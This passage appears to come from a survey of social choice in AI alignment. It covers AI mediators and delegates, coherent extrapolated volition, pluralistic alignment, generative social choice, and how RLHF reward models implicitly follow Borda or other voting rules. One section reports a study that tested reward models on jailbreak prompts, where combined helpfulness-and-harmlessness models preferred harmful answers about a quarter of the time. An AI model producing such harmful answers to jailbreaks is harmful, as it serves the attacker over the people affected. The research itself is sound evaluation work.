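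Tessler and colleagues answer this kind of objection in their 2026 paper. The paper does not name Volpe, whose article appeared after they first presented their work in April 2025. They use "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. A statement can therefore report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. A fair process may also lead people to accept a result they still dislike. On this view, the machine's statement is a starting point for further discussion, negotiation or a vote.

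This defence of the machine is reasonable, but it weakens the case for deliberation as an alternative to voting. A precise account of a disagreement is useful, but it does not rank the options, so the group still needs a rule to choose between them. The defence also does not fully fit the experiments, because the researchers trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, and endorsement was one of their main measures of success.

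Deliberation can also help people accept decisions they disagree with, which political scientists call losers' consent. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested this with 181 people and proposals about work, such as a large increase in the minimum wage. Some participants explored a display that let them hear others describe the experiences behind their views. All participants then saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the display found the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more, and reported more understanding of other people. They were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed, and hearing different views sometimes made divisions more obvious. The experiment suggests that discussion can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change anyone's vote.

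### AI delegates

Mediation still takes participants' time, which limits how many questions they can discuss. Some researchers have therefore built AI delegates, which interview people and then deliberate on their behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first asked delegates representing simulated people to draft written policies. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the delegates already agreed. When the delegates then had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, disagreements appeared. This suggests that written consensus can hide disagreement, because general statements rarely force anyone to give something up.

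In the main experiment, 746 people in the United States each took part in three processes in random order. In one, they discussed a budget themselves with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, a delegate interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single system.

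Anthis and colleagues conclude that delegates closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 percent figure comes from a questionnaire after each process. The same calculation gives about 58 percent using the direct comparison at the end of the study, and 40 percent using ratings given during the processes. Direct participation was also a low standard, because the other members of the group were all AI agents. Participants split evenly when asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans, which none had tried in the study.

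A separate experiment used 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people to test what gives a delegate influence. The researchers measured influence by how similar the group's final budget was to the one wanted by the person the delegate represented. They calculated similarity by adding up the differences across the four priorities, halving the total and subtracting the result from 100. For example, someone who wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 has a similarity of 80 with a budget that gives 25 to each priority.

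Delegates had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Stating preferences as numbers and speaking later also helped, while instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference. In a repeat of the experiment using only Google's Gemini models, the final budget was on average 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes if their delegate had taken part in that discussion. Messages of 100 words instead of 5 brought the budget about 3.4 points closer, and the least cooperative setting brought it about 3.1 points closer than the most cooperative one. Message length or uncooperativeness alone could therefore have about half as much effect as having a delegate take part.

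These findings come from simulations, so they do not establish how much influence real users would gain. But they are a serious problem for a method whose main attraction is that better arguments should win. Delegates can remove differences in status and speaking time between people but introduce similar ones through their instructions and underlying models. For instance, delegates running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on four rival models.

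Habermolt, a public website, uses delegates more widely. A delegate interviews its user, saves what it learns and can then join debates while the user is away. In each debate, it writes an opinion, may propose a statement for the group, and ranks all the proposals. The Schulze method then picks the winner from the delegates' rankings. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) analysed 140 debates on the site.

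Language-model delegates wrote more similar opinions when they relied on saved notes than when they wrote after an interview with the user on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 with saved notes and 0.649 with topic interviews, on a scale where 1 means identical. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. The models may have filled gaps in their information about users with their own default tendencies. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who completed one may already have had more distinctive views.

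Users can correct anything their delegate writes, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked, in which case the site counted views they hadn't confirmed.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten of the debates. No method was best both at producing statements that delegates recognised as their own and at producing statements specific enough to act on. Naming a responsible body or a deadline gives somebody a reason to reject a statement, so seeking agreement favours general language. Other AI models judged the statements, so this is weaker evidence than a test with human participants, but it fits how easily the delegates in Anthis and colleagues' study agreed on written policies.

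### Coherent extrapolated volition

A still more ambitious proposal is to predict where an ideal discussion would end instead of holding one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a future AI system far more capable than any human should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more like the people they wished to be.

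In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would go against his request but satisfy the wish behind it. Extrapolated volition applies the same reasoning more broadly, including to values that people would give up after more reflection. The system would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky also thought that stopping the system from doing something should take less agreement than making it act.

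The proposal is appealing because nobody has to write down the right values in advance. A system built to follow the majority opinion of 1700 might have preserved slavery, whereas one built to follow what people would think after learning and reflecting more could allow for moral progress. The proposal also gives the programmers no more say than anyone else, at least in principle.

One difficulty with predicting what people would want if they knew more is that they could not easily check the prediction. Anyone who rejects it can always be told that they do not yet know enough. A user of Habermolt, by contrast, can read a delegate's opinion and say that it is wrong.

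Extrapolated wishes may also fail to converge. More knowledge can settle a dispute about which box holds the diamond or what a policy would cost, but it may not settle how much freedom to give up for equality, since two people could know all the facts and still disagree. The order in which someone hears new arguments might affect what they conclude. People also disagree about what counts as an improvement, since one person may wish to be more devout and another less so.

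Defenders can reply that people would still agree on a good deal, such as avoiding extinction and curing painful diseases, and that the proposal was never meant to decide everything. Where wishes conflict, the system would not act. This makes the proposal safer, but it gives no answer to the questions that divide people, which are the ones that require a method of collective choice. The system could answer more of them if it required less agreement, but it would then be holding a vote among idealised versions of people, and someone would still have to choose the voting rule.

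## The case against a single value function

People usually add up utilities, count votes or deliberate to reach one result for the whole group. Two camps reject that goal. Pluralists argue that an AI system should preserve disagreement instead of settling it, since a language model can give different answers to different people. A second camp thinks preferences are the wrong thing to combine, and that AI systems should follow norms or principles that people can justify to one another.

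### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. Suppose someone asks whether to tell a friend that the friend's partner is cheating, and 70 percent of the public would say yes.

- An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, so it would give the case for telling and the case for keeping quiet. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
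- A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user or developer chooses, such as a religious tradition or a school of ethics.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. It would say yes 70 percent of the time.

Giving a range of answers is useful for advice, but it can create false balance by giving a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one. Steering is useful for customised assistants, but a steerable model may fall back on stereotypes if someone asks it to speak for a large group. Mirroring a population is useful for simulating surveys, but the model then repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues also report evidence that standard training moves models further from the distribution of human opinions.

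Researchers have built versions of all three. One early system for presenting a range of views combined models of particular communities with another model that summarised their output. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to present that range by itself. For steering, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists reward models fitted to individual users and methods that infer a group's preferences from a few examples.

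*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that all three forms account too little for how societies organise and contest values. Power and institutions influence which opinions are common, so a model that mirrors a population's opinions also reproduces that influence.

### A mixture of reward functions

Because standard RLHF uses a single reward model, a response that 70 percent of annotators prefer can crowd out one that 30 percent prefer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models instead and giving each a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the models that score the first response higher have a combined weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. With a 70–30 split, the models that score the majority's choice higher would have 70 percent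 of the weight.

Developers can then train a separate language model on each reward model. They can show users the outputs of all the models, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. These three options roughly correspond to the three forms of pluralism.

The ensemble does not need a reward model for every annotator. Suppose developers could copy the preferences of *k* annotators chosen at random. If a share *p* of the population prefers one response to another, the expected squared error of the sample's share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). With 25 annotators, this is at most 0.01, or a root-mean-square error of ten percentage points, however large the population is.

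In practice, developers don't know any annotator's full preferences. Halpern and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so they approximate one by fitting the first reward model to the annotators' vote shares and each later model to the errors that remain. They tested ensembles of up to eight small models on four datasets, one of which used scores from other models in place of human annotators. Two to four reward models were enough to match the vote shares better than any single ranking could, and the gains levelled off at about six.

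A single ranking is easy to beat because it treats every pair as unanimous. On a 70–30 split, its squared error is at least 0.09, while a Bradley–Terry model can predict the split exactly by giving the two responses scores about 0.85 apart. The main benefit of an ensemble comes later, when each reward model is used to train a language model with its own point of view.

The mixture may also differ from the real population. Consider two populations that rank three responses as follows.

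| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Half the people | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| The other half | C, B, A | C, A, B |

In both populations, every comparison between two responses splits 50–50. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population, and A is nobody's favourite in the second. An ensemble can therefore match every comparison and still contain a model whose top-ranked response is nobody's favourite. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which developers could overcome only by collecting richer information, such as full rankings.

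They also show how to remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, while losing little accuracy. This would keep out extreme views, but it could also remove harmless views that are simply rare, which would work against the purpose of the method.

### Proportional shares

If 51 percent of people prefer A and 49 percent prefer B, a model trained only to maximise its score will always produce A. Nash learning, the method based on maximal lotteries, has the same result. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. If 40 percent of people rank B first and the model produces it 20 percent of the time, B gets half its share. They judge a model by the lowest such fraction for any response.

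Choosing a random person's favourite would give each response a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal that share, as the two populations in the table show, but they do put an upper limit on it. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to each alternative, so the share who rank A first can't exceed the lowest share A receives in any comparison. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this limit. In the earlier example, where three voters ranked the options ABC and two ranked them BCA, this gives A a probability of 60%, B 40% and C zero, which matches the share of voters who ranked each option first.

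| | Worst comparison | Upper limit | Probability | Actual first places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 prefer it to B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 2 of 5 prefer it to A | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | Nobody prefers it to B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The method works perfectly here, but not in the populations with 50–50 splits. There it gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, including the one that is nobody's favourite, so the two favourites get only two thirds of their share. With *M* responses, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee each response more than 2/*M* of its share, which is 2 percent for 100 responses. The results can be much better when only a few responses have serious support.

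Proportional shares also conflict with majority rule. A is the Condorcet winner among the five voters, so a Condorcet method would always choose A, while proportionality requires giving B some chance. Kim and colleagues added a setting that adjusts the balance between the two aims and tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the most proportional setting, each film got at least 49 percent of its proportional share, and the method's choices beat a random film in 60 percent of comparisons. At the most majoritarian setting, the choices won 78 percent of comparisons, but some films with supporters were never chosen.

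The proportional method, like maximal lotteries, suits repeated choices, such as film recommendations, better than single important ones. It gives no share to a compromise that everyone ranks second, and neither does following a randomly chosen voter.

### Different answers for different groups

Random choice is unnecessary if a system has information about the user. Suppose half of all users value response A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half have the opposite values. Any fixed mixture of the two responses gives users an average of 0.5. A model that can distinguish the two types can give everyone their preferred response, for an average of 1.

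In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) apply this idea to groups that developers list in advance. But groups overlap, since one user may be young, a parent and an expert. Twenty overlapping groups can produce more than a million combinations, most with too little data to learn from.

The algorithm keeps one mixture of responses and one weight for each group. It serves each user a blend of the mixtures for that user's groups. After the user compares two responses, it updates only those groups' mixtures and weights. With enough data, a group's members do not, on average, prefer any fixed mixture by much to what they receive, and this holds for every group at once. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but it is larger when the smallest group is rare. The algorithm also has a guarantee about distortion,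 the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the utility people actually get.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the new algorithm on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For each of six overlapping groups, one of which was everyone, they calculated a ratio showing how much better the group would have done with its own best fixed mixture. For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.08 with the new algorithm and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better under random choice than under Nash learning.

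This is good evidence that one policy can neglect subgroups even when the choice is simple. But the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the data, and the guarantee covers only groups that someone has listed.

Full personalisation would give each user a separate model of their preferences. This would account for differences in taste, but one person provides little data, so developers have to assume that people who seem similar want similar things. Halpern and colleagues also warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce users' biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation. They keep their ensembles small partly for this reason, though they did not test whether small ensembles reduce these harms. Personalisation also takes no account of other people. A user may want help writing a cruel message, and the recipient has no say in the model's training.

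### Generative social choice

A group may want to know what its members think before it decides anything. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that turns many people's written opinions into a short list of statements, or slate, in which each statement should represent an equal share of the participants. The statements may contradict one another, whereas the Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a group can accept.

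The method uses a language model for two kinds of query:

- A discriminative query predicts how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement.
- A generative query writes a new statement that a given number of people in a group would rate as highly as possible.

Fish and colleagues prove that the slate is representative if the model answers both kinds of query perfectly. They test the model's accuracy separately.

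Balanced justified representation is a standard for judging whether a slate of *k* statements represents the participants. It matches each statement to an equal number of people. The slate fails if there is a group of at least 1/*k* of the participants who all rate their assigned statements below a certain level, and some possible statement that they would all rate at or above that level.

Suppose six people want a slate of two statements, so each statement represents three people. Four people hold one view and two hold the opposite. They rate three possible statements from 0 to 6 as follows.

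| | Four people with the first view | Two people with the second view |
|---|---|---|
| Statement for the first view | 6 | 0 |
| Statement for the second view | 0 | 6 |
| Vague compromise | 3 | 3 |

A slate that lists only the compromise, twice, fails the test because any three people with the first view are a large enough group to have their own statement. All three would rate the first statement 6, compared with 3 for the compromise.

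The method builds a slate one statement at a time. It first picks the statement with the best third-highest rating, because each statement has to represent three people. The first statement wins with a 6, and three of its supporters leave the pool. One person with the first view and two with the second remain. The compromise is the only statement that all three would rate above 0, so it completes the slate. No group of three can now object, because only three people are less than fully satisfied and they don't agree on an alternative.

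The test protects minorities only if they are large enough and agree with one another. A slate with two copies of the first statement would also pass, because the two people who reject it are too few to claim a statement.

Large groups are a technical problem because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues proved that if each generative query can cover only an eighth of the participants, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially. But the worst case requires very strange opinions, with a separate statement for almost every possible set of people. If opinions have more structure, the method can use random samples whose size does not depend on the number of participants.

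In August 2024, for a revised version of the paper, the researchers tried the method on abortion policy. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views at length and to rate five example statements on a seven-point scale. The language model GPT-4o predicted ratings it had not seen with an average error of 0.93 points. The model was worse at finding groups of people who could agree, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that step and had GPT-4o write a statement for each cluster.

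The final slate had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one. Eighty-four said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

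The result is impressive for five short statements, but the researchers chose the matches after seeing the ratings, to make the average as high as possible. They also asked GPT-4o to write five statements from the same opinions without the rest of the method. Under the same matching procedure, 78 people gave that slate one of the top two ratings. The method's advantage was clearer in the test of representation. The largest group that could object to the method's slate, using a statement from the other slate, had five members, compared with nine for GPT-4o's slate. A violation would have required 20, so neither slate failed, but nobody can test a slate against every possible statement.

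Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the method in a second paper, also titled *Generative Social Choice*. Their version limits the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements. Suppose nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view. A slate with one short statement for each side would make opinion look evenly divided. Their condition gives nine tenths of the words to the majority's view. This shows how common each view is, although printing a percentage beside each statement would be simpler.

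They also drop the assumption that the language model is always right. The larger the model's errors, the larger or more dissatisfied a group must be before the method guarantees it a statement. They tested their system, PROSE, on drug reviews and on comments about improving a city, and it did better than four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality.

### Why preferences may be the wrong material

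Pluralists still start from preferences, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are a poor guide to what even one person values.

Their first argument is that a preference contains too little information, because it shows that someone chose A over B but not why. People's reasons usually involve richer concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, and a system without information about those reasons may predict preferences badly in new situations. For example, someone who prefers a blunt review of their essay because they value honesty and want to improve may not want the same bluntness at a funeral.

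A second argument is that some values have no common scale. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they risk severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option and still not be indifferent between them. A slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice for an indifferent person, but it might not settle theirs. Their preferences are then incomplete, and no value function can represent them exactly.

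Preferences also change, sometimes in response to addiction or oppression. A system that tries to satisfy someone's current preferences could change them in ways the person would not endorse.

These problems become worse when developers combine preferences from many people, because people may be answering a different question from the one that matters. If most users say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, that does not show that the model should do it. Similarly, if most annotators fail to notice a certain kind of discrimination, a majority vote will label it harmless.

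Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. A general-purpose assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant, which they suggest means admitting uncertainty about what a person wants, helping with hard choices without claiming to know the best option, respecting the person's values as well as their immediate requests, and refusing to harm others. They expect many AI systems with different norms. They oppose a single system that maximises the combined preferences of humanity, because it would have to solve a planning problem too large to solve and would concentrate enormous power in whoever built it.

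They note that RLHF already works partly in this way. Annotators often judge which response is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they personally like. Their choices are then evidence about the standard that training is meant to target.

This is a strong argument for asking better questions, but better questions don't remove disagreement. Two annotators who both want a good assistant may still disagree about whether it should help with a legal but risky diet, because one thinks respecting autonomy matters more than preventing harm and the other thinks the opposite.

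### Fair principles and moral graphs

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral principles.

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the idea in *A matter of principle? AI alignment as the fair treatment of claims* (2025). They criticise two common goals for AI systems, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". Both goals give too little guidance when several people's interests are at stake, and neither justifies a system's behaviour to the people it affects. For example, a user who asks an assistant to investigate a neighbour has an interest in an answer, but the neighbour has a claim to privacy. Gabriel and Keeling think that AI systems should follow principles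 from a fair process, and that the strength of a preference does not settle whose claim should win.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman describe their method for collecting values directly. A language model interviews each participant about how an AI system should respond to a difficult request. The interview is meant to identify what the participant thinks is worth paying attention to in that situation, which the model summarises as a value. Participants then consider pairs of values and judge whether someone who moved from the first to the second would have become wiser. These judgments form links in a network called a moral graph, and the values that people consider wisest in a situation become the target for the AI system.

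The researchers tried the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. They report that 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had defined in advance who counted as an expert.

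These results are encouraging on a subject that usually divides people, but they measure satisfaction with the process, and the researchers did not train a model on the graph. People may agree on a value such as "help her think clearly" and still disagree about what the model should say.

### Choices that bind everyone

The main reply to both camps is that some choices have to be the same for everyone. A steerable model needs default behaviour for users who don't choose a perspective. A rule about which requests a model must always refuse has to cover every user, or people will switch to the setting that allows what they want. A legislature has to pass one law on abortion even if five different statements can describe the public's views.

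Pluralist methods also depend on shared choices about which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a model may adopt, which population it should mirror and which groups deserve protection. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the first three cases. These choices can reproduce the original dispute. If some people regard a view as hateful and others sincerely hold it, they disagree about whether it belongs in the range of reasonable answers.

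Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that a model should answer questions on controversial topics so that the largest possible share of people on each side would say the answer fairly includes their perspective, with equal approval from all sides. Like Remesh's scoring, this rule favours an answer with 70 percent approval on each side over one with 90 percent on one side and 50 percent on the other. The rule is pluralist in spirit because the winning answer may describe several views, but it still combines judgments, and someone has to decide what the sides are.

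The second camp faces the same difficulty. If everyone affected has to agree on a norm, one person can block it, so the group needs a rule for what happens when people disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that AI developers will need ways to combine judgments. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over the use of their work, and that in some disputes about harm, all the weight might go to the person who objects most strongly. They see these rules as tools that people should judge by their results, not as definitions of what is right. Gabriel considers three ways to identify fair principles: looking for an existing consensus such as human rights, asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and using social choice theory. The third again requires choosing a rule. A moral graph also depends on counting judgments, so it could contain a Condorcet cycle.

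The reply therefore shows that we can't avoid rules for collective choice altogether. It doesn't justify a single value function, because choosing a default requires only a winner, not a number for every response a model could give. Different shared decisions can also use different rules. A majority vote may be good enough for the default length of an answer, while a rule about private information might give a veto to the people whose information it is.

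The pluralists' best response is to keep shared decisions few and make defaults easy to change. A user who dislikes long answers loses little from a default that takes seconds to switch off. This works only if people use the option, because if most people never change a default, whoever sets it makes the choice for them. The evidence from Habermolt is discouraging, since few users there revised their delegates' opinions.

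## How reward models trained on human feedback combine conflicting judgments

Developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons by choosing a loss function, which measures how badly the model's scores fit the comparisons, and searching for the scores that minimise it. When annotators disagree, the scores have to favour some annotators' judgments over others'. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) therefore describes loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences, even when the designers meant to take no side.

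### Why the scores follow Borda's rule

Suppose an annotator prefers response *x* to response *y*, and the reward model gives them scores *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*). The Bradley–Terry loss for this comparison is

log(1 + *e*^(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*x*)))

Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Putting *x* ahead by 2 reduces the loss to 0.13, while putting *y* ahead by 2 raises it to 2.13. Because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, the gap that minimises it reflects how annotators split when they disagree about a pair. If 60 percent prefer A to B and the data contain no other pair, the best gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in A's favour. Minimising the loss on a single pair therefore gives the majority's choice the higher score, as An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note in *Differential Voting*. Borda's rule arises only when one set of scores has to fit many pairs.

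The proof assumes that the whole population compares every pair of responses equally often, and that each response can have any score. Let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the share of people who prefer *x* to *y*, and let *S*(*x*, *y*) be the share that the scores predict, which is 1/(1 + *e*^(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*x*))). Raising *r*(*x*) slightly changes the total loss at a rate proportional to the sum of *S*(*x*, *y*) − *P*(*x*, *y*) over all the other responses *y*. At the minimum this sum must be zero for every response, so

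average of *S*(*x*, *y*) over all *y* = average of *P*(*x*, *y*) over all *y*

The right-hand side is the average support for *x* in paired comparisons, which is its Borda score. If *x* has a higher reward than *z*, the rewards predict that *x* does better than *z* against every third response and beats *z* in a direct comparison. So *x* has the higher predicted average and, by the equation, the higher actual average. Ranking responses by reward is therefore the same as ranking them by Borda score.

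Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to early work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, apply the theorem to RLHF. They add a small penalty on large scores, because unanimous preferences can otherwise push the best scores to infinity. The penalty doesn't change the ranking.

In the earlier example, where three voters rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA, average support is 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. Solving the equations gives B a score 0.31 higher than A's and A a score 1.24 higher than C's.

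| Comparison | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model favours B although a majority prefers A. No set of scores can fit all three comparisons, because if A were slightly ahead of B and B far ahead of C, A would have to be even further ahead of C, and two of the five voters prefer C to A. The scores that fit best reverse the close result between A and B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile, with colours as the options, and calls the result counterintuitive. Defenders of Borda's rule would disagree, and a developer who uses the usual loss sides with them, perhaps without knowing it.

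### One verdict for each pair

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the annotators' labels to a majority vote before fitting the scores. Every share then becomes 1 or 0, and a response's average support becomes the fraction of its contests that it wins. The reward model now follows Copeland's rule and puts A first, but it ignores the size of each majority.

Often only one person labels each pair, so there is no vote to take. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice when it violates basic conditions from voting theory. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, part of the answer is that RLHF follows majorities and picks the Condorcet winner if a single evaluator labels each pair.

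With one label per pair, every vote share is again 1 or 0, so the argument for Copeland's rule applies. But each "majority" is only one person, which makes the result less reassuring than it sounds. If a randomly chosen voter from the example labels each of the three pairs, the labels put A first 36 percent of the time and B first 40 percent of the time, and they form a cycle in the remaining 24 percent. A reward model trained on many similar pairs also has to average over their labels, which turns single labels back into vote shares and leads back towards Borda's rule.

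Developers who want a different rule can change the loss. An and colleagues propose a loss that levels off as the gap between two scores grows. In its sharpest form, it counts the preferences that the scores overrule, so it follows Kemeny's rule and puts A first. They designed another loss for Copeland's rule, but they prove that it follows the majority only for one pair of responses at a time. With several responses, the sharpest form of this second loss also minimises the number of overruled preferences, so it too follows Kemeny's rule.

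### Hidden context

People's judgments often depend on facts that the reward model never receives, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. They imagine a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. If 80 percent of the users come from high-income families, most of the feedback will favour other content, and the reward model will give a low score to any mention of the grants. The model has no input for family income, so it gives the same low score when the user is a student who couldn't afford college without a grant. More feedback from the same users would only make the developers more confident in this score.

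The annotators' instructions can be hidden context too. In a widely used dataset from Anthropic, half the labels record which response is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each jailbreak came with one safe and one harmful response.

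| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both halves of the data preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time. A harmful answer to a jailbreak is usually more "helpful" than a refusal, so when a single score combines labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, the helpfulness can outweigh the harm.

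The last row shows the researchers' remedy. Their model predicts a range of possible scores for each response, and a wide range is a sign that the labels conflict. They rank responses by a value near the bottom of the range. The improvement came from using this low value, since the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1 percent of the time when they ranked by its average score.

Cautious scoring is a useful safeguard when the conflict is between helpfulness and harm. But as a general policy, it penalises any response that divides people, including information about Pell Grants. It could therefore make the chatbot even less likely to mention the grants.

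### Near-duplicate responses

Adding a slightly worse copy of A to the five-voter election made A win under Borda's rule, and reward models inherit this weakness.

This problem is likely because language models, as Halpern and colleagues point out, tend to repeat the same few answers in slightly different words. The number of versions of an answer in the data therefore depends on how developers sampled and filtered the responses. Developers can easily remove exact copies but have more trouble catching paraphrases.

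Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that the reward function learned by standard methods can change substantially when someone adds a near-copy of a response to the data, however close the copy is. To fix this, they represent each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together, and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of the two responses.

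They illustrate this with a square whose sides have length 1 and responses at three of its corners.

| Response | Weight before | Weight after adding a near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

Most of the original response's weight shifts to the near-copy, but their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the original had alone. The other weights hardly change. As the copy moves closer to the original, its effect on all the scores approaches zero. The weighted method still ranks responses by average support, but each region of the space counts roughly once, however many responses it contains.

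The researchers also ran a small test with the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and acted as three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions that mentioned romance scored highest on the original data, but those that mentioned art scored highest after near-copies were added. With weighting, adding the near-copies barely changed the average scores for the three topics.

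This supports the theory, though the annotators were simulated and the researchers don't claim to know how common such duplicates are in practice. The method also depends on how developers measure similarity. Two answers about a drug dose may differ by one digit and still need very different scores. And since the weights depend on volume, a response can get more weight because it lies next to a large empty region where no sensible answer would fall.

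### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers Q to P, a reward model that can set each response's score independently will score Q higher. Anyone who prefers P to some third response must also prefer Q to it, so Q has more average support. Real reward models instead calculate scores from features of the text, which lets them score responses that nobody has labelled. But changing the formula to correct one score also changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can score P above Q even when everyone prefers Q.

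They studied linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. Developers get such a model if they keep a language model's internal representation of each response fixed and train only a final layer on top. The original proof uses six responses. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a version with four, and the numbers below follow its design. Two of three annotators judge responses only by helpfulness, and the third only by safety.

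| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| R | 1 | −2 | 0.49 |
| S | 6 | −8 | 0.87 |

Q is slightly more helpful and slightly safer than P, so all three annotators prefer Q. They split two to one on every other pair. The linear model with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss has weights of about −0.55 on helpfulness and −0.52 on safety, so it scores P above Q.

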